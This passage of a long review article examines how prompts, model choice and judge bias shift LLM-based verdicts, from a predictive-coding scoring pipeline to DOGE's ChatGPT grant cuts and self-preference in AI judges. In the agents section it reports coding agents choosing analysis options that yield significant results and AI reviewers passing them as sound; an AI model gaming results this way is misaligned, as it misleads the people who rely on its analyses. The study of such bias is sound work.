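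*Neural mechanisms of predictive processing*, a review by a much larger group (Aizenbud, Audette and colleagues, 2025), defines a local oddball as a deviation within a sequence and a global oddball as a deviation across sequences. The review deliberately keeps the name of a stimulus separate from its interpretation, because an experimenter can't be sure that a response is an error signal. It agrees that adaptation can distort simple oddball tests, but it also describes a control in which the experimenter shows the same stimulus in a random series, where it is just as rare but breaks no pattern. If the response is larger when the stimulus does break a pattern, adaptation is a poor explanation. A judge using the pipeline's definitions has some reason to discount evidence from local oddballs, even in studies that used this control.

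The glossary also handles adaptation oddly. Two of the 12 suppression factors describe habituation and the passive fatigue of synapses, which are the rival explanation for local oddball responses. A paper that finds them still earns points for predictive coding. Both factors count only in the local context, so they can widen the gap between local and global scores. Suppose every factor has a score, and the ten shared factors average 0.411 in both contexts. If the two adaptation factors average 0.7, the local average is:

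$$\frac{10 \times 0.411 + 2 \times 0.7}{12} \approx 0.46$$

That would produce the whole reported fall of 0.049 with no change on the other ten factors. The authors had a sound reason for the restriction, since they didn't want simple fatigue to count as evidence of learning a long sequence. But the restriction also means that the two averages cover different questions.

Several factors also overlap. Under ubiquity, four factors cover whether the mechanism works similarly from V1 to the prefrontal cortex, whether error activity appears at most levels, whether the mechanism is present at all levels, and whether it is absent from all but one end of the hierarchy. A single finding can shift all four scores, down if early visual areas are silent or up if errors appear everywhere. Because the factors are weighted equally, this one issue can account for up to a third of the hypothesis's score.

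### How much three factors can matter

Suppose a study scores 0.5 on all 12 factors of a hypothesis, so its average is 0.5. Now replace three of the factors with others on which it scores −0.1:

$$\frac{9 \times 0.5 + 3 \times (-0.1)}{12} = \frac{4.2}{12} = 0.35$$

The average falls by 0.15, nearly as much as the largest fall the pipeline found (0.158). Nulls make the average even easier to shift. If the paper addresses only four of the 12 factors, replacing one of them has the same effect, because (3 × 0.5 − 0.1) / 4 is also 0.35. Some of the pipeline's averages may rest on even fewer, because the authors guarantee only that each had at least three scored factors.

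If the new factors score −0.1 in both contexts, a swap like this lowers both scores equally and leaves the gap between local and global unchanged. To create the gap, the new factors would have to score well for local oddballs and badly for global ones. Factors that require responses in early sensory areas would do this for the outlier study.

Supporters of predictive coding could reasonably argue for different factors. Some versions of the theory place the error calculation in a neuron's branches, called dendrites, instead of in dedicated error neurons. The corpus includes papers on these versions, but one of the glossary's factors is the presence of upper-layer cortical neurons that signal errors and project to the next area. A supporter of the dendritic version would probably drop that factor. The glossary also has no separate context for mismatches between an animal's movement and what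 it sees. Aizenbud and colleagues treat these mismatches as a major category, and researchers have used them extensively to test the theory.

Nejat and colleagues acknowledge that another set of definitions, such as one based on variants of predictive coding, could shift the results. They did not try one, so the size of any shift is unknown.

### Papers that never ran the test

Every study in the pipeline has a position in both contexts. But four of the 31 papers predate the local–global task, which dates from 2009, so they cannot contain results from it. These include a 1982 paper on the retina and a well-known 1999 model of the visual cortex. The glossary defines a global oddball loosely enough to cover other kinds of surprise that depend on context, but a judge that scores these papers for global oddballs is often inferring what they imply.

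This weakens one of the paper's more striking claims, that the outlier moved in the same direction as the rest of the literature, only further. Nejat and colleagues take this to mean that the literature largely agrees with predictive coding for local oddballs and much less so for global ones. That reading is favourable to the outlier study, because it makes the study an extreme case of an existing trend. But if a study has good local evidence and never tested global oddballs, and a judge gives it a low positive global score instead of a null, it appears to move towards the outlier. Judges were instructed to use nulls in such cases, but every study received scores in both contexts, which suggests that they didn't always do so. Separating the studies that ran a global test from those that didn't would help to settle the matter.

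The choice of papers, by contrast, probably raised the theory's scores. About two-thirds of the 31 are models, theories or reviews rather than new experiments, and most came from a list meant to represent predictive coding. A paper that proposes a theory usually supports it. Nejat and colleagues also cite, but did not score, a 2021 study by Solomon and colleagues that found limited evidence of prediction errors in the visual cortex of macaques and humans. Including it would probably have lowered the theory's scores and made the outlier less unusual.

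A corpus of a theory's leading papers should score well under almost any rubric, so the positive averages are weak evidence that the pipeline was fair and little evidence about whether predictive coding is true. They do count against the crudest suspicion, that the authors built a pipeline to make the theory lose, because authors who wanted that would be unlikely to have chosen these papers.

The pipeline never scored predictive routing, Bastos's framework, which might have been the obvious beneficiary of such a plan. The paper therefore has no basis for declaring it the winner and doesn't do so. The two theories also share some predictions. In predictive routing, fast gamma rhythms carry unexpected input up the hierarchy and slower alpha and beta rhythms carry predictions down. The glossary lists both patterns as support for predictive coding. The corpus includes a 2020 paper by Bastos and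 colleagues on predictive routing, so evidence for predictive routing can raise the score of predictive coding, the theory it is supposed to replace.

### Ten judges and few outside checks

The panel's ten models are less varied than their number suggests. Four are community versions whose names or descriptions suggest they learned from another model, a process called distillation. Three appear to have learned from Claude and one from Gemini. Models that learned from the same model may share its mistakes, so ten matching scores can amount to fewer than ten independent judgments.

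All ten judges also relied on one vision model to read the figures. If it misread a graph, every judge received the same misreading. The model was instructed to map what it saw onto the predictive coding glossary, so the glossary affected the evidence before any judge applied it as a rubric.

The final table has only one row for each pairing of a model and a paper, 310 in total, so readers cannot tell a real difference between two models from ordinary variation between runs of the same model.

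Nejat and colleagues report no blinding, such as removing authors' names or titles from the papers, and the outlier study's title and abstract state its conclusion. They also report no preregistration, so readers can't tell whether the authors settled the glossary before they saw any scores. Although they checked some of the logs by hand, they report no scores from human experts to compare with the models'. A few neuroscientists from outside the group could manage thirty-one papers, especially if they scored only a sample of the factors.

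The authors have been more open about the pipeline itself. Its code, glossary and prompts are public, so a supporter of predictive coding could change the disputed definitions and rerun it. The scores are harder to get. The authors write in one passage that the full outputs are in the public repository, but in the data statement they offer the outputs on request and promise to deposit them later.

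### A pipeline with the opposite stake

Another AI system has scored the same theory, predictive coding, for an organisation that probably favours it. *A Living Meta-Analysis Architecture for Active Inference* (2026) comes from the Active Inference Institute and two other bodies. Active inference is a theory of perception and action closely related to predictive coding. The system applied a language model to the abstracts of 819 papers and scored eight hypotheses. Five of them, including predictive coding, scored above 0.83.

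Nejat and colleagues' averages for the theory range from 0.28 to 0.51. The difference can't be treated as the operator effect, because too much else differs. The institute's system read abstracts instead of full papers, drew on a literature written largely within the theory, and gave more weight to highly cited papers. It also scored predictive coding as one hypothesis and didn't separate local from global oddballs. Its authors warn that nobody has checked the extracted claims by hand, and that publication bias and the positive tone of academic writing inflate the scores. They trust the rankings more than the numbers.

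A fair comparison would give both systems the same papers and exchange the rubrics. The two groups have published enough for someone to attempt this. Until someone does, the contrast shows only that two pipelines can give the same theory very different scores without either group acting dishonestly.

### What a larger group did instead

The review by Aizenbud and colleagues covers the same dispute but gives no score. The Transmitter's *A community-designed experiment tests open questions in predictive processing* gives an organiser's account of how the review was written. The organisers put a draft online in 2024, before a conference workshop, and gave full editing access to anyone who wanted to take part. More than 50 scientists joined over a year and left over 1,900 comments. When people disagreed about a passage, they cited papers and argued in the margin until they reached a consensus.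 When a question came up about a study, they sometimes tagged its authors, who often replied.

Nejat, Maier and Bastos co-wrote the review, as did Westerberg and Xiong. It isn't independent of the people behind the pipeline, but they had to share control of the text. At least six other papers in the pipeline's corpus have an author who also worked on the review, including papers on dendritic errors and on the inhibitory neurons that might calculate predictions. Jordan Hamm, who co-wrote the January 2026 preprint that contradicts the outlier study, also took part. Contributors to the review could change a definition they objected to, whereas researchers whose papers were in the pipeline had no say in its glossary.

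Aizenbud and colleagues found agreement on some points, such as the role of inhibitory neurons and signals from higher areas in shaping responses to a mismatch, but conflicts over differences between species and what each layer of the cortex does. According to The Transmitter, the review raises the possibility that the brain uses a "bag of models", with different mechanisms in different situations. If so, an average across those situations could hide where the theory works and where it doesn't. The pipeline's split between local and global oddballs is a step towards finding those limits.

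Consensus has its own weaknesses. Fifty people can settle on wording vague enough for all of them to sign, and those who think the whole subject is misguided are unlikely to volunteer for a year of comments. Consensus is also slow. The review took a year to write, while a pipeline can score a new paper as soon as it appears. But the group used its disagreements to design an experiment, which compares several types of mismatch, including unexpected sequences, missing stimuli and breaks between movement and vision, to find out whether they share a mechanism. The Allen Institute in Seattle began running the experiment in April 2025 and has been posting some of the recordings within weeks of collecting them.

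## How prompts and model choice change a verdict

The two pipelines that scored predictive coding differed in too many ways to show which setting mattered, but experimenters can find out by changing one setting at a time. Their results bear on two ways an operator can get the verdict it wants. It can steer the model with an instruction that favours one side, or it can search through many settings that look neutral and keep one that produces that verdict. Either can happen by accident. Anyone who reads the prompt can spot steering, but a search shows up only in the runs that the operator discarded.

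### Sociology articles before friendly and hostile judges

Rival schools of sociology disagree about what counts as good research. Positivists, for example, think science can measure social facts objectively, while postmodernists deny that anyone has a neutral standpoint. In *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?*, Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda (2026) tested whether a prompt could make an LLM judge take sides in these disputes.

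For their first study, they asked ChatGPT for pairs of schools of thought whose followers consider each other's work worthless. It listed eight pairs and wrote the database searches that found articles from each school. The sample contained up to 100 recent articles per school, 1,490 in all.

The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and it saw only each article's title and abstract. Its standing instructions came from the UK's national research assessment, which scores work from 1* to 4* for originality, significance and rigour. Each article then went through five versions of the request:

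- a neutral request to score the article's quality
- the same request to a "follower" of the article's own school
- the same request to a follower of the article's school who opposes the rival school
- the same request to a follower of the rival school
- the same request to a follower of the rival school who opposes the article's school

The researchers ran each version five times and averaged the scores, because the model gives most articles a 3* and a single score is not very informative.

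Articles scored highest when the judge followed their own school, but only slightly higher than with the neutral prompt. Their scores fell by more than that when the judge followed the rival school, and fell most when the judge also opposed their own. That openly hostile prompt gave the lowest average for 14 of the 16 schools. In most pairs, the neutral judge gave both schools similar scores, and one school gained a clear lead only when the judge followed it.

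Hostility therefore affected scores more than sympathy did. If an operator believes in theory A, a critic who looks for inflated scores for A might find almost nothing. The bias would instead lower the scores for rival theory B, and the critic would have to rerun those with a neutral prompt to detect it.

Some of the rival school's lower scores may reflect general severity, though, because judges who opposed it also gave lower scores to their own school. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that the sample included stray articles from the rival school, that the model misread some articles, or that any mention of opposition made it more cautious with praise.

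The second study used prompts that an operator might write in good faith. The researchers removed the schools' names and replaced "oppose" with "attach less value to". One prompt told the model that it believed "the social world is governed by discoverable regularities" and that science can measure social facts objectively. Someone who put that in a rubric could easily see it as a description of science. The study used the same model, with five repeats, on 3,940 articles from ten schools.

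The judge that held the rival belief and valued the article's approach less gave the lowest average score for seven of the ten schools of thought. For six of those seven, the neutral and friendly judges' averages lay outside the 95% confidence interval of that lowest average. Interpretivist research, which studies how people create meaning in everyday life, had the largest drop in score when the judge held positivist beliefs. Marxist sociology and materialist feminism did not score lower when the judge held rival beliefs.

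The model also wrote a short report with each score. Some reports included praise for an article's fit with a named school, but Thelwall and colleagues couldn't find one that gave poor fit as the reason for a low score. The criticism in one 2* report was that the article stayed within existing debates instead of advancing them, which a reviewer could say of almost any article. Asking an AI judge to explain its decision therefore isn't enough to reveal a partisan prompt.

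Both studies have weaknesses. When one author classified 200 articles from the first study without seeing the answers, only 66% matched the right school and nearly a quarter matched the rival. These errors should blur the contrast between the schools, so the true effect is probably larger, but the results for any single pair may be wrong. Better searches raised the match to 87% in the second study. Both studies cover one discipline and one small, old model. A stronger model might resist a partisan instruction or follow it more faithfully. The studies also don't show that the model favours a school when nobody tells it to.

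### A government prompt with an undefined term

A prompt can favour one side without mentioning a belief. In March 2025 two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Donald Trump had set up to cut federal spending, began reviewing grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) reconstructed the review from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

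Before Justin Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh first met the agency's leaders, Fox had searched grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and had sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He admitted that these labels were subjective. Cavanaugh testified that the purpose of the team he led was to cut spending by "useless small agencies". ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) quotes him as saying that reducing the federal deficit mattered more than the income that grant recipients might have lost.

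NEH staff had rated each grant's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Fox used ChatGPT to find more grants to terminate among those rated not applicable. According to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, he submitted 1,162 descriptions.

Fox's prompt began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told the model to respond factually in under 120 characters, starting with yes or no and adding a brief explanation. The version in Fortune (2026) also includes an instruction not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description", which is missing from the court's version. At least one answer in the court record contains "this description", so either Fox's wording varied or the model didn't follow the instruction.

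Fox admitted that he hadn't defined DEI and didn't know how ChatGPT understood it. The words "at all" made the test very broad, since most work in the humanities has something to do with culture, identity or a group of people. The model also had little information. Schuessler (2026), in *DOGE's AI tool leads to sweeping humanities cuts*, reported that the two men gave it short summaries instead of looking closely at the projects, and Cavanaugh testified that they didn't read the applications.

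ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry got cities to rewrite their building codes. It also answered yes for a whaling museum's new pavilion, apparently because the museum had promised an "inclusive" experience, and for a plan to digitise old books with movable flaps, which it described as "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts". Other answers did fit the question as Fox understood it. He defended the yes for a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour in the Holocaust, saying the project was "inherently related to DEI".

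In early April 2025, DOGE terminated more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Two recipients said they had taken leave from their jobs because their grants required it. The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, didn't know ChatGPT had written the explanations. He asked DOGE to spare grants whose explanations showed no connection to DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused.

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She ordered the government to rescind them but didn't require it to pay the money immediately. The government had argued that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon answered that DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the results. She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument".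 The ruling concerns limits on government and doesn't bind private operators, but by the same reasoning they are responsible for verdicts that follow from their prompts.

It's harder to say how many cancellations the prompt caused. Only about 40 grants from Joe Biden's presidency survived, and the case includes a separate group of recipients whose grants DOGE cancelled without marking them as DEI. A "no" therefore gave a grant little protection, and some "yes" answers may only have supplied reasons for cancellations that would have happened anyway. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from Fox and Cavanaugh's repeated requests what they wanted. She may be right, but such a loose question could produce the same answers without any inference about the user. Since the spreadsheet is among the exhibits, a researcher could rerun the grant descriptions through ChatGPT with a definition of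 DEI and count how many answers change.

### The same disputes under a different model

An operator who writes a fair prompt still has to choose a model to run it on. Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends some customer complaints to Kleros, a platform where randomly selected members of an online community act as jurors. In Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean describe an experiment in which AI models decided 99 of these cases. Each model received the same instructions and decision rules as the jurors.

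| Model | Customer wins | Company wins |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

The jurors' decisions were closer to Opus 4.7's than to ChatGPT's. All three models sided with the company in most cases, so Ast and his co-authors go too far in concluding that models can have opposite leanings. The Claude versions seem to differ in how much a customer has to prove. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it. Opus 4.7 found for the customer. Opus 4.8 accepted that Lemon's defence was weak but still found for the company, because the customer hadn't proved the claim.

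The two versions disagreed on 11 cases, and 10 of those changed from a customer win to a company win. If changes were equally likely in either direction, a split at least that lopsided would occur only about 1% of the time. But the article reports no repeat runs of the same version, so some of the 11 changes may be ordinary variation between runs. The comparison also can't show which version was right, because a stricter burden of proof might be the correct reading of the rules.

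A company that knew these numbers could name the stricter model in its contracts, and the clause would look neutral to customers. Nothing suggests that Lemon has done this. An operator can also change its verdicts unintentionally by accepting a model update.

The authors propose that operators disclose the model and version, let parties object to a model, and use panels of several models. They have a stake in the last proposal because Kleros already settles disputes with panels. Ast founded and runs Kleros, George is its director of research, and Dean sits on its supervisory board. They disclose these posts and have released the data.

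Their own results show that a panel can reduce the effect of one model's quirks, but will still favour one side if most of its members do. The two Claude versions both ruled for the customer in four cases. ChatGPT ruled for the customer in three, so adding it to form a panel that decides by majority could give customers at most three more wins. Customers would win between four and seven cases, compared with 14 under Opus 4.7 alone.

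### Picking one setting or searching through many

An operator who tried all three models before choosing one could pick among results ranging from 3 to 14 customer wins. Varying the prompt as well would give the operator more options. Baumann and colleagues measured how much such a search can change the results.

Baumann and colleagues collected 37 social science tasks in which a model labels texts. In one, the model labels sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. A researcher can use the labels to test a hypothesis, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. The team tested 2,361 hypotheses with human labels and then with labels from 18 models, using five to seven prompts per task. They counted a conclusion based on model labels as wrong if it disagreed with the one based on human labels about whether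 a difference was statistically significant or about its direction.

A configuration, $\phi$, is a model together with its prompt and other settings, and $\Phi$ is the set of reasonable configurations. If $\hat\theta(\phi)$ is the conclusion a configuration gives and $\theta^*$ is the correct one, the risk of error is the average over all of them:

$$\text{Risk} = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[\mathbb{1}[\hat\theta(\phi) \neq \theta^*]\big]$$

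The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. An honest operator who picks a reasonable configuration and sticks with it faces this risk. An operator who wants a particular wrong conclusion, $\hat\theta'$, needs only one configuration that gives it:

$$\text{Feasibility} = \mathbb{1}[\exists\, \phi \in \Phi : \hat\theta(\phi) = \hat\theta']$$

The gap between the two is large, even though GPT-4o had the lowest overall risk of the 18 models.

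| Wrong conclusion | GPT-4o, average over prompts | At least one configuration of any model |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference where there is none | 26% | 94.4% |
| Misses a real difference | 32% | 98.1% |
| Reverses a real difference | 4% | 68.3% |

The last column includes small models that a careful researcher might avoid. Even with only the seven best models, a search could produce a false difference for 69.7% of the hypotheses where none existed and hide a real one 68.1% of the time.

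The search also failed for about 30% of hypotheses. Seven models with at least five prompts each make 35 or more attempts. If each attempt independently had a 26% chance of producing a false difference, the search would almost never fail. The errors must therefore cluster, with some conclusions holding under every reasonable setting while others change easily. Conclusions close to the threshold for statistical significance were the most fragile, with error rates approaching 70%. The equivalent for an adjudicator is a close verdict. If the operator published the verdicts from every setting it tried, readers could see whether the result was fragile.

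Prompt style had little effect on average. The amount of detail in a prompt and the use of worked examples accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors. This doesn't contradict the sociology studies, because their prompts told the model what to value. A partisan prompt pushes results in one direction, whereas neutral rewording scatters them, which gives someone looking for a particular result more to choose from.

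Accurate labels didn't reliably prevent errors either. In one task, labels that scored 93% on a standard measure of accuracy still led to wrong conclusions half the time. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Larger ones made fewer errors, so current models probably do better, although the gains from size were already shrinking.

### AI agents that search by themselves

An AI agent that writes and runs its own analyses can search through settings within a single job, possibly without its operator noticing. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) compared agents' choices with the results those choices produced. The two choices that most affected statistical significance were how to measure employment and whether to adjust for differences between chains. Agents picked an option between 2 and 12.6 times as often when it gave the most significant result. Their p-values also bunched just below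 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, which is a common sign of searching.

Reviewing the finished analyses didn't expose this. Two leading models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, judged up to 99.5% of them methodologically sound. The behaviour varied by model and context. Claude explicitly refused to pick the most compelling finding.

Even if no single agent searches for a favourable result, an operator can choose among agents to get one. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 Claude Code agents tested the same six hypotheses about market quality on ten years of trading data from one investment fund. The agents disagreed about as much as teams of human researchers do. An operator who ran many agents could publish only the result it preferred, without writing a biased prompt. Bertran and colleagues found that switching the underlying model also shifted agents' conclusions, even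 among analyses that had passed an AI review.

Telling an agent to search for favourable results can change what it counts as success. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked Codex for the defensible results that best fitted a hypothesis, it more often adopted a rule that either of two tests was enough to support the hypothesis (5 of 20 runs, up from 1). If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is almost 10%. A reader who checked only the threshold for each test would miss the change.

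Pressure towards a result doesn't always make an agent less accurate. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) gave agents prompts designed to make them search for a published result. Codex became more accurate, largely because it persisted through errors, and its failure rate per task fell from 17.8% to 0.5%. But the published result was the correct answer in this test, and the same persistence could do harm if an operator wanted a wrong one.

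Operators can limit the search by fixing their choices in advance, but they won't think of every choice. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) points out that about a third of the 1,120 items that Bertran and colleagues recovered from agents' analyses fell outside the team's list of categories. In one example, a decision missing from the list changed the conclusion.

### Which corrections helped

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels to prevent errors. The simplest was to analyse only the human labels. With 100 human labels, this produced false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. With 1,000 labels, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion fell to about 20%.

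Two statistical methods use the human labels to correct for the model's errors. Both reduced false positives, one of them to the standard 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But they also raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels without correction. Using human labels to choose the most accurate model lowered the risk by only about four points compared with always using GPT-4o.

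These corrections address honest mistakes. Baumann and colleagues recommend preregistering the models and prompts and reporting the results from all of them to counter deliberate searching, which makes a search much less useful to an operator.

The human labels were also easier to trust than most judgments in an ongoing dispute, because the researchers had removed texts on which annotators disagreed. Labels cannot be used to settle which of two theories is right while experts still disagree. But experts on both sides can often agree on smaller questions, such as whether a paper tested a particular prediction, and an operator can compare the model's answers with theirs on a sample of papers.

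## Bias in the judging model, and what hiding names removes

A verdict can be biased even if the operator fixes the documents, model and prompt in advance and publishes every run, because the model itself may be biased. The bias researchers have studied most is self-preference, a judge's tendency to score output from itself or its model family higher than the quality warrants. This can affect a dispute if one side used a language model to write its case, or if one model summarised the evidence before another scored it. An operator who picks a judge from the same family as one side's writing tool could favour that side without knowing it.

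### Separating bias from quality

The easiest measure of self-preference is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer over a competitor's. A high win rate doesn't prove bias, because the judge's answer may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known correct answers to separate bias from real differences in quality. Stronger models picked their own answers more often, but much of this preference was for answers that were in fact better. Judges favoured their own wrong answers mostly on questions they were bad at answering.

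A live dispute has no list of correct answers. A researcher can still hold the answer fixed and change the judge, as Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues did in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026). They gave 620 questions from practising US physicians to eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without seeing who wrote them. For each answer the researchers calculated

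$$D = \bar r_{\text{others}} - r_{\text{own}}$$

where $r_{\text{own}}$ is the rank an answer got from the model that wrote it, and $\bar r_{\text{others}}$ is its average rank from the other seven. First place is rank 1, so a positive $D$ means that a model placed its own answer nearer the top than the others did. Because every judge ranks the same text, a model gets no bias score just for writing well.

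All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Four of them show why the win rate is misleading (the ranks follow from the win rates and differences in the paper):

| Judge | Own answers' rank from this judge | Their rank from the other seven | Difference | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
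| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 | 56.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked itself first, but the other judges also ranked it near the top. GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower win rate but three times the bias.

The average of 1.22 slightly overstates how far each judge moved its own answer. A judge that raises its own answer by one place lowers the other seven by a seventh of a place on average, so the ranks an answer gets from other judges are slightly too low. Correcting for this gives a lift of about 1.07 places.

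Self-preference was about the same (1.26 places) when the judges had no rubric, and smaller (0.53 to 0.62) when they ranked simulated consultations instead of single answers. Physicians haven't finished their own review, so it's unknown whether the models' rankings match expert opinion. Holding the text fixed also can't rule out real disagreement about treatment. A model that rates one drug as the best first choice will recommend it and mark down answers that recommend another.

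Guessing can look like self-preference in studies that count how often a judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one, because a judge that can't tell the two apart will do so about half the time. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies with a matched control group of outputs. Uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and half of the reported values lost statistical significance.

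Guessing could explain part of the medical result for Qwen. A judge that ranks at random gives every answer an average rank of 4.5, which is better than weak answers deserve. But random ranking would worsen the rank of Claude Opus 5's answers, and it couldn't improve the rank of GPT-5.6 Sol's from 4.7 to 1.7.

Some models have the opposite bias. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected 20 models' answers to 100 everyday requests and had two other models score them. They treated two answers as equally good if their scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer from such a pair, whichever came first, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer from pairs of equally good answers by other models.

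Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had a bias close to zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229.

These results depend on the two scoring models, whose scores agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.66). If those models overrated Claude's answers, Claude was right to reject those answers. The medical study found that a later version, Claude Sonnet 5, favoured its own answers by 0.65 places. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and methods differed, but an operator can't assume that a model's bias on one task will carry over to another.

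### Judges that favour their model family

An operator might try to avoid self-preference by never letting a model judge its own writing. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that never scored their own answers still favoured other models from their family. They used four families of open-weight models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), 194 prompts, and every pairing of families in both orders, which produced 9,312 judgments.

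Comparing a judge's support for its own family with other judges' support for that family helps separate bias from answer quality. Qwen's judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available wins, while judges from the other families gave them 54.4%. Yi's judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, while the other judges gave them 42.1%. Each judge therefore gave its own family 7.6 percentage points more than the other judges did. On this measure, all four families showed a preference of between 3.4 and 8.4 points. The more obvious measure, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi neutral because it almost entirely tracks the quality of the answers, with a correlation of 0.95.

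Familiarity is a likely cause of this preference. A language model assigns a probability to each token it reads, and on average a judge gave each token about twice the probability when the text came from its own family. Adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

The order of the answers was a bigger problem. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the winner changed in 55.4% of pairs. Random choices would change the winner only half the time, so some judges must have been choosing partly by position. If an operator shows each pair in only one order, the verdict could depend on which side came first.

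### AI reviewers and AI-written plans

A physics study suggests that an operator couldn't remove a judge's bias just by choosing a model from a family that neither side had used, though this would avoid family preference. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) had a human researcher and three AI assistants each write a one-page plan for each of eight research projects. ChatGPT corrected the grammar of the human plans so that mistakes wouldn't give them away. Four senior researchers and two newer AI models then scored the 32 anonymous plans from 1 to 5 on four criteria. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did the same in an extra test.

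| Reviewer | AI-written plans | Human-written plans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 3.51 | 3.52 | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.47 | 3.59 | 0.88 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 4.41 | 3.47 | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.24 | 3.72 | 0.52 |

The two main AI reviewers scored AI-written plans about a point higher than human-written ones, and their combined scores favoured the AI plans in all eight projects. The human reviewers preferred the human plan in five of the eight. The AI reviewers showed no preference for their own vendor, since both gave their highest average to ChatGPT's plans (4.63 from Claude and 4.66 from ChatGPT). For clarity and structure, the AI reviewers gave AI plans close to full marks and human plans 3.75.

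Nobody carried out the plans, so the study can't show which reviewers were right. The sample included only eight human-written plans, one of which the human reviewers scored at just 2.4. Those reviewers often disagreed with one another, and they also co-wrote the paper. Still, the AI and human reviewers clearly rewarded different things. If one side of a dispute submits a brief written by a model and the other side writes its own, an AI judge may favour the first side, whichever models are involved.

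### Why nine judges can be worth two votes

A panel best reduces the effect of one model's quirks when its judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on pairs of sentences in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Each model classified the second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it, or doing neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority.

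If two judges' errors were unrelated, their correlation would be 0, and if they always made errors on the same items, it would be 1. The average was 0.391. A formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors were uncorrelated, the denominator would be 1, and nine judges would count as nine. Adding judges soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.391, five judges count as 1.95 independent votes, and even an unlimited number couldn't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The ten judges who scored predictive coding would count as about 2.2 votes if their errors were equally correlated.

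The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than its best member (71.8%). Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

Choosing one judge per family didn't help, and the number of effective votes fell to 1.93. The two judges with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

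Some of these errors may be fair readings of ambiguous sentences, since the majority of 100 people can be wrong. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. The correlation may be higher or lower in a dispute between scientific theories. An operator could estimate it from smaller questions on which both sides agree.

The operator's choice of panel members can also affect the verdict. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of model families on a panel altered 18.5% of outcomes relative to a balanced panel. Even a unanimous verdict from nine models may therefore partly reflect which nine the operator chose, and it can be much weaker evidence than it seems.

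### What labels do to a score

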